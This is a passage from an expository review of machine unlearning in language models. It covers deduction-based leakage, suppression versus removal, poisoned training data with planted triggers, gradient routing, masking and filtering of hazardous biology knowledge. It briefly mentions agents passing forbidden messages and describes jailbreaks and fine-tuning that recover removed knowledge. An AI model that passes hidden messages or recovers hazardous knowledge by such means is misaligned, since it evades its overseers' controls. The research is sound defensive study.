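Facts left out of the unlearning examples matter even when the goal is to remove a single fact, because the model may retain some that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of removing the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can extract those two facts and deduce the removed one.

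They call a fact "deeply unlearned" if it no longer follows from what the model retains. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew at the start, $U$ the facts it lost and $R$ a set of rules for deduction. $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything the rules can derive from them. A method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

There are often several ways to do this. If the facts above were the only ones, the model would have to lose the target fact and either the marriage or Xavier's fatherhood.

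Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs. They wrote 48 rules about families and trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the facts. They then used four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to remove 55 relationships one at a time. For each target, they worked out minimal sets of facts whose loss would make it impossible to deduce. "Recall" is the share of such a set that the model lost, for the set where that share is highest, and "accuracy" is the share of facts outside that set that it kept.

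No method achieved 0.8 on both measures. Gradient ascent could make a model forget the target alone with little other damage, but to reach a recall of 0.8 it also erased at least 23% of the other facts, even on the model where it did best. That is a lot of damage for removing one fact, and even a recall of 0.8 may not be enough, because the sets are minimal. A model that loses only part of one, and nothing else, still has enough facts to deduce the target.

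Forgetting did spread somewhat in this experiment. At that level of recall, gradient ascent on the two larger models preserved over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the other family relationships. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models forgot more of the family relationships because these are closer to the target, which was also a family relationship. The wording could also be responsible, since the family questions all took the form "Who is X to Y?", while the questions about birth years, birthplaces and jobs were worded differently.

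Newer work studies larger models and knowledge they acquired in ordinary training. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, mapped the relationships between characters in the Harry Potter novels and kept those that each model recognised. They targeted the 100 relationships with the most chains of supporting facts. After unlearning, they scored each chain by its weakest link. A chain scored 0 if the model was as confident of that link as before, and 1 if the model now got any fact in the chain wrong.

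Unlearning only the targets in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, gave an average score of about 0.8 for four of the five methods. Other facts about nearby characters changed much less. Gradient ascent, for example, left 88.5% of those answers the same. If the supporting facts had changed as rarely, a chain of three would have contained a changed answer only about 31% of the time. Some partial losses of confidence also count towards the score, but forgetting seems to have spread to the supporting facts in particular. The choice of targets may have contributed to this spread, because they were the best-connected facts in a single fictional world and some may have been links in one another's chains.

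The same forget set had very different effects under other conditions. On Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.57. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones. The scores then ranged from −0.64 to 0.11. A negative score means that the model became more confident about the supporting facts. The model's knowledge and the examples were the same in both Qwen experiments, so the examples alone don't determine how far forgetting spreads.

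Their remedy is to add supporting facts to the forget set. Adding all of them did too much damage, and with gradient ascent on Gemma, every answer about nearby facts changed. So they search for chains that support the target, then select the group of facts that breaks every chain with the least estimated damage to the model's other knowledge. With this selection, gradient ascent on Gemma scored 0.69, up from 0.55, and left 90.5% of nearby answers unchanged. The improvement is modest, and the search has to start from a target that somebody has already named.

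Evaluations are starting to account for deduction. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether related facts left in the unlearned model are enough to infer the forgotten one. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) extends such tests to types of multi-step reasoning other than simple chains.

### Paraphrases and slightly altered pictures

Unlearning sometimes fails to remove even a rewording of the same fact. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "real" forget set, the passages in the training data, from an "ideal" one that also includes every statement with the same meaning. It cites earlier work in which models that had unlearned TOFU's question-and-answer pairs could still answer paraphrased questions. One likely reason is that TOFU's questions follow fixed templates, so a method can suppress the template without affecting the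 fact.

How far forgetting should spread depends on the request. Xu and colleagues separate instance-level requests, such as removing one clinical record, from domain-level requests, such as removing everything about Harry Potter. If a hospital asks to remove one record, the model should also forget paraphrases of that record but keep its knowledge of medicine. Developers worried about hazardous biology usually want domain-level forgetting, but may have only enough examples for instance-level forgetting.

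A similar problem occurs with images. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained without the forgotten pictures. The two can behave alike on those pictures but differ on slightly altered copies. If the unlearned classifier recognises an altered copy and the retrained one doesn't, the paper calls this residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, over 7% of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge after changes too small for a person to notice.

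They also prove that some disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose unlearning satisfies the standard definition of closeness to retraining, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Under certain assumptions, the chance that the two models disagree on a given picture, or on some slightly altered version of it, is at least about

$$\frac{2\delta}{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

when pictures have a large number of pixels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to about 2%. One of the assumptions is demanding, though: the two models must agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are therefore better evidence than the theorem. As a partial remedy, Hsu and colleagues propose further training that penalises the model for recognising altered copies of the forgotten pictures.

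### Forgetting that spreads across a subject

RMU's results on WMDP are the best-known example of forgetting that extends beyond the unlearning examples. The forget set and the biology questions drew on the same papers, so the lower scores on those questions may largely reflect the loss of facts that were in the forget set, tested in a different format. RMU also unintentionally lowered performance on introductory virology and computer security, which is better evidence that the forgetting spread.

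This is unsurprising, because RMU acts on activations rather than on the probability of particular words. If a question about viruses produces activations like those of the forget set, RMU will change them too, even if none of the papers contained the answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found some support for this by varying the text used for unlearning. They compared RMU with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. RMU did better when the forget set was related to the test questions but didn't necessarily contain the same facts. Gradient difference did best when the forget set had the same multiple-choice format as the test and the loss covered only the answers. They cautiously conclude that RMU may generalise more.

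### Suppression and removal

When a model stops answering questions about a subject, the information may be gone from its parameters (removal) or still there but harder to extract (suppression). Further training often restores unlearned knowledge, which suggests that much of what researchers call unlearning is suppression.

Deeb and Roger give removal an exact definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a world where it was 1949, and suppose developers in both worlds train a model and then unlearn the date. If unlearning has removed the information, nobody can tell from the final parameters which world a model came from. More formally, let $Y$ be the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. Removal is complete when

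$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, for instance.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it with held-out facts. They collected facts that reveal very little about one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided them at random into two groups. They applied unlearning to both groups, then used the first to try to recover the second. Since the first group doesn't reveal the answers in the second, any facts recovered must still have been in the model. As a check, they tried the procedure with random birthdays that a model had never been taught. Its accuracy reached only 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected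 from guessing.

The held-out facts had been in the forget set, so the test measures how thoroughly unlearning removes the facts it targets and gives little evidence about its effect on facts outside that set. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. For facts learned in the model's original training, at least 88% of the accuracy came back with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

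The results differed for birthdays that the researchers had taught the model in a short additional round of training. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers left less than 35% of this information recoverable, although RMU still left most of it recoverable. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that experiments on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. The warning applies to TOFU, and so to the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Their measurements show that the requested answers became less likely, but not whether the model had lost the facts.

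A low score on the held-out test would not prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts might not help recover the others. In one attempt to create a difficult case, Deeb and Roger trained a model to conceal the birthdays of some people and not others. The test brought its accuracy on the concealed birthdays back up from 35% to 83%.

The way facts came back also suggests how forgetting may spread. The two groups of facts had almost no information in common, so the unlearning methods must have affected both through something more general, perhaps by making the model do badly on questions of a certain kind. Such a block would also affect related questions outside the forget set. RMU fits this explanation, since it seems to spread further than gradient difference and left more of the birthday information in the model. Two comparisons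 are not enough to establish a rule, but when unlearning affects facts outside the forget set, it may tend to hide them rather than remove them.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access. Suppression could therefore be sufficient for a company that keeps its model's parameters private and monitors its use, but it is much weaker protection if anyone can download the parameters.

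### What determines how far forgetting spreads

The gradient calculation suggests that, in general, forgetting spreads where the model uses the same parameters in the same way, but it is hard to predict where that will be. In TOFU, the model's gradients showed no sign that two facts about one author have more in common than facts about two different authors, although a person would say they do. In the Harry Potter experiment, unlearning damaged supporting facts more than their neighbours, but only with some models and some kinds of training.

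Broader examples may help unlearning reach material they leave out. The biology documents that Li and colleagues used for RMU have little in common except their subject, so a change that affects them all is likely to affect other text on the subject too. The 100 pairs in the TOFU experiment looked just like thousands of pairs about other authors, so the forgetting would have had to become tied to 20 particular names. But the two experiments also used different methods and different kinds of knowledge, so breadth may not explain the contrast. The larger TOFU forget sets produced no more spread than the small one.

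Unlearning a skill should work differently from unlearning a fact, because different uses of a skill share components. Forgetting how to write one kind of program would probably make a model worse at writing others. This would help a developer whose forget set omitted some harmful uses of programming, but it would also damage the harmless uses. Experiments on this are hard to design because, as Deeb and Roger point out, coding is hard to divide into groups of examples that reveal nothing about each other. They filtered WMDP before using it partly because some questions tested skills. Kim and colleagues likewise study only facts about people and leave procedural knowledge for later.

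Tendencies might spread even more easily. The gradient calculation also applies to ordinary training, with the sign of the step reversed, and in emergent misalignment, narrow training had wide effects. Unlearning a tendency from a narrow set of examples could in principle have equally wide effects. But the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues that mixed ordinary conversations with insecure code is evidence against this, because good behaviour spread to most situations but not to prompts that resembled the code.

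Kim and colleagues had put the omitted facts into the model themselves, so they could calculate a gradient for those facts and see that the facts had survived. Developers can't run the same check on a capability they don't know about.

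## How far can a few examples or faulty labels go?

Developers often learn about a harm from a few examples, long before they have a full set. An audit of part of the training data might turn up some sabotaged files, or a monitoring team might save ten transcripts in which agents pass forbidden messages. On standard benchmarks, unlearning with a small or damaged forget set works nearly as well as with the complete one, but those benchmarks may be easier than the real problem. Developers can also intervene during training, and some of the methods for doing so still work well when some harmful examples are missed.

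### Small and damaged forget sets

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, unlearned with only random samples from WMDP's forget sets. Wang and colleagues, whose study of noisy forget sets introduced the general unlearning objective given earlier, kept every document but altered the text. They hid 30% of the tokens at random, had a language model rewrite the text, or had it add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text) as it rewrote. Both groups applied RMU to Zephyr-7B. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

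| Experiment | Forget set | Biology questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | None (original model) | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| | Complete | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| | Random 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| | Random 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | None (original model) | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| | Complete, undamaged | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| | 30% of tokens hidden | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| | Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
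| | Rewritten with watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |

The samples and the damaged texts did about as well as the originals. NPO also needed only about 5% of the biology documents, and three sampling methods more elaborate than random selection did no better. But unlearning became less effective when more than about 30% of the tokens were missing. It was also less effective with a stronger watermark, which made the text clumsy and repetitive and left biology accuracy at 37.6%.

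RMU normally goes through its forget set once, but with 1% of the documents it needed over 70 passes to get a comparable result. That is about 70% as much text as one pass over the full set, so the total amount of training was similar. This suggests that, on this benchmark, the number of updates matters more than the number of different documents.

Models unlearned from small samples may be less robust. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on up to 600 unrelated examples, such as school mathematics problems, the models unlearned from small samples recovered more of the biology in some of the tests, and recovered it faster, than those unlearned from the full set. There was no real difference under an automated search for prompts that bring back forgotten answers, which raised biology accuracy by about 21 points with the 5% sample and 22 with the full set.

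### Generalisation or easy benchmarks?

One explanation for these results is that the unlearning depends mostly on vocabulary. Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 pick out the words in each sample most relevant to biosecurity, then ran RMU on those words alone for 300 passes. This reproduced most of the effect. When they gave the resulting model the start of a passage about bacteria, it continued with nonsense, as models did after unlearning on full documents.

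Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the important words alone worked about as well as complete documents. In one example, the rewritten passage still had 94.5% of the important words. They conclude that unlearning depends on deep meaning rather than surface wording. But a list of technical terms without grammar conveys little beyond its subject, so the result could also mean that RMU responds to characteristic words. If so, a harmful document that avoids those words might escape unlearning.

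The other main evidence is that models unlearned from damaged and undamaged text got the same questions wrong, with over 93% overlap. Two models that each got about 68% of the questions wrong independently would share only about 68% of their errors, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But it doesn't prove that both models lost the same knowledge. Both might be confused and always choose the same letter, for example, which would also produce nearly identical mistakes.

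Both groups also used MUSE, a benchmark for removing books and news articles. Pal and colleagues again found that a small sample was enough to reduce the model's ability to recite the full forget set, including passages outside the sample. Unlearning some paragraphs of Harry Potter probably made the model lose some general ability to recite the books, rather than erasing the other paragraphs one by one. This would resemble the shared block that Deeb and Roger's experiments suggested.

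In Wang and colleagues' MUSE tests of damaged text, all the versions they tried cut the recitation score from 99.8 to almost zero, but two other scores were less reassuring. The first measures how easily an outsider can tell that the books were in the training data, and the ideal score is zero. It was −57.5 before unlearning, −42.1 after unlearning with clean text, and −53.4 with rewritten text. The second, for knowledge the model was supposed to keep, fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with clean text and to 50.7 with rewritten text.

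Pal and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks are too easy because the documents in each forget set overlap a good deal. They expect that small samples would do much worse if the documents were independent. TOFU's facts about separate invented people come closer to that condition, and Kim's group found that forgetting did not spread there. Pal's group left TOFU out because they considered its main statistical test too insensitive.

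The samples were also random, which matters more than their size. A random 5% of a biosecurity corpus probably covers each of its main subjects, but the researchers could draw that sample only because experts had already compiled the full corpus. A developer who has just discovered a new harm has only the instances that happened to surface. Ten transcripts from one user might all involve the same trick, and these experiments don't show that unlearning them would affect a different one. The benchmark results do suggest that a developer with a few varied examples needn't wait for thousands more.

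### When the missed examples stay in the training data

The WMDP experiments made no further use of the documents left out of a sample. Many other unlearning methods use the rest of the original training data as their retain set. If some harmful examples remain in that set, training on them teaches the model what it is supposed to unlearn. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in cases where a developer discovers that somebody has manipulated some of the training data but can identify only part of the manipulated data.

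Let $S_m$ be the manipulated examples and $S_f \subseteq S_m$ the ones the developer has found. The share identified is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

Corrective unlearning succeeds if the model becomes accurate on the kind of input that the manipulation affected and stays accurate elsewhere. Retraining without $S_f$, the standard of comparison for privacy, is a poor standard here. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that the problem gets harder as the identified share of $S_m$ falls, because the retain set is everything except $S_f$ and so still contains the rest of $S_m$.

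Goel and colleagues tested this on small photographs. In one experiment, they added a patch of white pixels to 500 training pictures, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same class label. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to that class. In the other, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the manipulated pictures, chosen at random.

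Retraining did nothing to remove the planted patch's effect until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned pictures. With 70% found, 150 would remain among tens of thousands of clean ones, which was evidently enough for the model to learn the association again. For cats and dogs, retraining improved steadily as the share found rose. Most of the faster methods showed the same pattern as retraining, since their designers were trying to imitate it.

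Selective synaptic dampening was the exception. It calculates how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter, first on the flagged examples and then on the rest of the data. If the ratio $r_i$ of these two sensitivities exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks the parameter:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{\theta_i}{k\,r_i},$$

where $k$ is a constant. With only 10% of the poisoned pictures, this removed the effect of the patch. It had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs, and in the poisoning experiments it lowered accuracy on other pictures by about nine percentage points on one dataset and three on another.

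The ratios help explain the difference. In the poisoned model, a few parameters had extreme ratios, up to about 800, so a small sample was enough to locate them. In the model that confused cats with dogs, no ratio reached 200 and no small group of parameters stood out. A harmful capability that draws on many ordinary skills is probably more like the second case, in which dampening failed.

Newer methods need a smaller share of the harmful examples than retraining does. In 2025 Stefan Schoepf and colleagues introduced Redirection for Erasing Memory, which adds new neurons to a trained model and moves the unwanted knowledge into them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues report in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that the method works when developers have found only half of the harmful examples.

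Goel and colleagues made two generous assumptions in these experiments. They assumed that the identified examples were a fair sample of the manipulated ones, as they would be if a developer carefully inspected a random part of the dataset, and that no clean example had been flagged by mistake. Even with these assumptions, choosing the settings for each method was hard, because a developer who doesn't know the correct labels can't measure whether the correction has worked.

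### Gradient routing and absorption

If developers know the category of harm before training, they can prepare the model so that the harmful capability can be removed later. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed confining what a model learns from chosen data to one part of the network, which developers can then delete. For language models, they add extra neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch, directing what it learns from labelled words mainly into those neurons. They then delete the extra neurons and train briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

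The method's main attraction is that it can also work on examples without labels. Suppose the extra neurons have learned about viruses from labelled documents, and the model then reads an unlabelled document on the same subject. The extra neurons help predict its words and already do so fairly well. The prediction error is therefore small, so the rest of the network tends to learn less of the material. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

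They tested it on a small model trained to write children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total, and they labelled different shares of these stories. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than training only on the unlabelled stories did. A rival method, which uses separate modules for labelled and unlabelled text, failed unless every label was present. That supports the explanation, because modules that never process unlabelled text cannot absorb it. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and its performance fell further as they routed more text.

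A second experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, used much narrower labels. The researchers routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". They deleted the region, trained the model on ordinary text, and then retrained it on two documents from WMDP's biology forget set. Its loss on other documents from that set was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 tokens only reduced the 0.182 increase to 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in those documents.

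Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing a subject from a small sample of it, but the deletion was imprecise. Before the repair, it had raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.939, more than the 1.687 on the virology documents. Absorption can also take in things nobody chose, and a developer has little control over how far it extends. When the researchers routed the word "California" to one position in another model's activations, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida" became associated with that position too.

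### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the technique and called their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) in every layer. Call the reserved parameters $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and the others $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. They then divide the training data according to how confident a classifier is about it:

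- On text labelled as harmful, the whole model makes its predictions, but the update to $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ is zero, so only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ learns.
- On text labelled as harmless, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ is switched off, which teaches the rest of the model to work without it.
- On text without a confident label, training proceeds normally, and absorption has to do the work.

After training, they set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero. To measure how much gets past this, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

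$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

Filtering drops the labelled text, but the model learns from any missed text as usual, so leakage is 1 by definition. By contrast, leakage stayed below 0.02 in the largest model, even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. But the largest model had only 64 million parameters, so applying this result to commercial models would be a large extrapolation. The unlabelled stories were also selected at random from the same collection as the labelled ones, as were the samples in the WMDP experiments.

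Shilov and colleagues also examined which parameters unlabelled text would change in a trained model. Spanish text produced much larger updates than English text in the reserved parameters, as expected from absorption, but only slightly smaller updates in the other parameters. That small difference is hard to reconcile with such low leakage, and they suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

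They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles by subject, so articles on medicine or chemistry could contain biology without a biology label. At any level of general performance, masking left the model worse at biology than either of two filters did. One filter dropped only the biology articles, and the other also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did.

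### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at a larger scale. They had a language model extract key terms from WMDP's biology forget corpus and searched the training data for them. Over 90% of the documents had too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

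The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they could not see a list of possible answers, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats did not fully restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

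Filtering adds less computation than masking. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, whereas masking on Wikipedia slowed general learning by about 5 or 6%. Masking also left the model slightly worse at general text than ordinary training did. But masking produces two models from one training run, so a developer could give the complete version to trusted biologists, for example, and the reduced version to everyone else.

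Filtering's main weakness is missed labels. In the experiment with Spanish stories, a filter that missed even a small share of them left the model with much more Spanish than masking did. Developers can respond by removing more text, including some that is harmless. Shilov and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. They also cite research on deliberately poisoned data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If that holds for hazardous knowledge, larger models will need more accurate filters.

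On Wikipedia, masking and filtering were about equally hard to reverse. Training on a mixture of biology and other text brought a model's biology ability back to its normal level in 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the looser filter, and 350 after either the stricter filter or masking. The comparison is useful because all the models had the same design and training data. O'Brien and colleagues used a much larger model and a different test, so their 10,000 steps don't show that filtering lasts longer than masking.

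Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it finds while working. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same limitation. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, blocked such answers. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

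Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specific scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a dangerous request without precise knowledge. They present this as speculation, but if they are right, filtering would be of limited use against harms like deception.

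As of August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

Filtering and masking both require developers to choose harmful categories before training. If a harm outside those categories appears after release, they would have to retrain the model from scratch. Developers could avoid choosing harmful categories by training only on approved material, but that requires a list of everything the model should learn.

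### From one failure to a forget set

Data attribution offers a way to begin with a single observed failure. It estimates which training examples made a particular output more likely, and a developer could use the highest-scoring ones as a forget set. A simple version uses the earlier gradient calculation with the sign reversed, because ordinary training lowers the loss. If $g_q$ is the gradient for a dangerous answer $q$ and $g_z$ the gradient for a training document $z$, one training step on $z$ changes the loss on $q$ by approximately

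$$-\eta\,\langle g_z, g_q\rangle.$$

If the inner product is positive, training on $z$ made the dangerous answer more likely. Each document's score is the sum of these effects over different stages of training.

Attribution could be especially useful when a failure looks nothing like its cause. In the original emergent misalignment experiment, a developer who searched the fine-tuning data for extremist politics would have found nothing, but attribution might have identified the insecure code. The developer could then have unlearned the whole dataset, or left it out and fine-tuned again.

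Attribution would be much harder for something learned in the main stage of training. Calculating a gradient for every document takes a lot of compute, and the scores don't provide a cutoff for which documents matter. If a model derived a poison from general chemistry, the highest-scoring documents might be textbooks that are too useful to unlearn. Attribution that starts from one leaked fact could also miss other facts about the same person, because their gradients may have no special connection, as in TOFU.

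Goel and colleagues consider a related approach, using the manipulated examples developers have found to detect the rest. They cite results in learning theory suggesting that this may be impossible when the known examples are few, the data is complex and the manipulation is subtle. In their poisoning experiments, a developer had at most 500 known examples, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Real attackers also try to make their changes invisible. How large and how representative a sample has to be is an open question.

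Attribution can start from less than the other methods, which need a category or a collection of flagged examples. But someone still has to notice the first failure. For example, nobody could have traced the OpenAI agents' notes to their origins in the training data until staff came across the message board.

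## Can the name of a subject replace examples?

A developer who has only a name for an unwanted subject can ask a language model to write the forget set. This works for some well-documented subjects, but the results vary a lot with the model and the unlearning method. For people and other named things, researchers can also prompt the target model to list facts about them and use that list. Skills and tendencies are harder to specify by name, and researchers have mostly left them for later work.

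### The textbook pipeline

Experts put a lot of work into WMDP's forget sets. According to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, this kind of curation may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They gave the job to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The user supplies only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity", and the model then writes a sort of textbook:

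1. It names ten subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four kinds of reader: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 10 × 20 × 4 = 800 points.
3. For each point, it writes five chapters, or 4,000 in total.

A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with WMDP's expert set and two cheaper alternatives. One was a list of 20,000 key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote when given the subject as a keyword. The other was text on the subject that an automatic filter picked out of a large collection. They tested each set with RMU, representation rerouting (the training method behind circuit breaking) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which is designed to remove whole concepts. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing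 gives 25%. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B scored 67.5% and Llama 3 8B scored 71.0%.

| Model | Method | Expert set | Textbook | Key facts | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | RMU | 30.9% | 30.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% |
| | Rerouting | 28.0% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| | ELM | 32.3% | 34.0% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Llama | RMU | 27.8% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 56.7% |
| | Rerouting | 29.2% | 37.7% | 67.2% | 26.8% |
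| | ELM | 56.7% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 39.6% |

The textbook did about as well as the expert set on Mistral. On Llama, it did much worse with RMU, leaving accuracy at 49.2% compared with 27.8% for the expert set, but it did better with ELM. The filtered text sometimes gave the lowest accuracy, usually with more damage to the model's other abilities.

To take that damage into account, the researchers combined both effects in one score,

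$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r,$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in WMDP accuracy and $S_r$ the average percentage change on three general tests. With RMU on Mistral, for example, WMDP accuracy fell by 54.2% with either the expert set or the textbook. General performance fell by 5.2% with the expert set and 9.4% with the textbook, which gives scores of 24.5 and 22.4. The expert set scored higher in five of the six biology comparisons.

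The textbook's results were closer to the expert set's on cybersecurity. In five of the six comparisons, accuracy after unlearning was lower with the textbook or within three percentage points of the expert result. The exception was ELM on Llama, where accuracy was 35.9% with the textbook and 28.4% with the expert set.

On Harry Potter, the textbook worked better than excerpts from the novels. With RMU on Llama, it reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books from 75.6% to 26.2%, whereas the excerpts reduced it to 36.8% and ruined the model's performance on school mathematics. This is possibly because a textbook states facts about the story directly, as the questions do, while a novel scatters them through dialogue and description. The overall size of the advantage is uncertain because the published results repeat the same accuracy figures for both forget sets in two of the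 six comparisons.

### Does variety help?

Zhu and colleagues designed the three steps to make the text more varied, and tested this by removing the steps one at a time. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which rises as the passages in a set share more of their wording. For biosecurity, Self-BLEU was 0.758 with the full pipeline and 0.930 when GPT-4o-mini just wrote chapters on the subject. The same change lowered the combined score $U$, averaged over models and methods, from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter, but hardly affected it for cybersecurity.

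Whether the full biosecurity textbook worked better than the simplest version depended on the method, which the averages don't show. With rerouting on Llama, the full textbook cut accuracy to 37.7% and the simplest version only to 64.1%. But RMU cut accuracy further with the simplest version on both models, to 25.1% instead of 30.9% on Mistral and 40.9% instead of 49.2% on Llama. RMU pushes all forget-set activations in the same direction, so it may benefit less from variety in the forget set. This would fit the finding by Pal and colleagues that a list of biosecurity words reproduced most of RMU's effect.

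But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The list of key facts must have contained plenty of biosecurity terms, yet it had no effect when used with RMU on Llama. Parts of the textbook also have little to do with biological weapons. One sample passage discusses the consent of indigenous peoples, and another describes tea drinking as a health custom.

### Forget sets written by the target model

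GPT-4o-mini may write about things that the target model never learned, and unlearning unknown facts can damage a model's other knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tested an alternative with rerouting, in which the target model writes its own forget set. Mistral's accuracy fell further with its own biosecurity textbook (to 27.2%) than with GPT-4o-mini's (31.8%), but Llama's accuracy was higher with its own textbook (53.1%) than with GPT-4o-mini's (37.7%). Llama's textbook also worked worst on Mistral, so writing quality seems to have mattered more than whether the writer and the target were the same model. For Harry Potter, it made little difference which model wrote the text.

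Xu and colleagues, who distinguished domain-level from instance-level requests, developed a more elaborate version called BiForget. For a domain, the target model first lists relevant concepts or characters. It then responds to a set of prompts by writing questions, answers and other text about each one, at several levels of randomness. The program periodically checks whether new samples have noticeably changed the range of meanings in the collection, and stops when they haven't.

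BiForget then looks for material that ordinary prompts miss. It collects 1,000 samples using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also has the model write questions and answers on the subject and keeps 1,000 that look memorised. To test for memorisation, it examines the least probable words in a passage. If even those have fairly high probabilities, the model's training data probably included something like the passage.

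With RMU on Llama 3 8B, BiForget's set reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 71.1% to 26.5%, slightly lower than the 28.4% with the expert set. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.7%. In the same comparison, the textbook reduced biology accuracy to 33.0%, much lower than in Zhu's experiment, but MMLU accuracy fell to 45.0%. The two groups therefore seem to have found different points on the same trade-off. Unlearning with the textbook can remove most of Llama's biology score if the developer accepts a lot of other damage.

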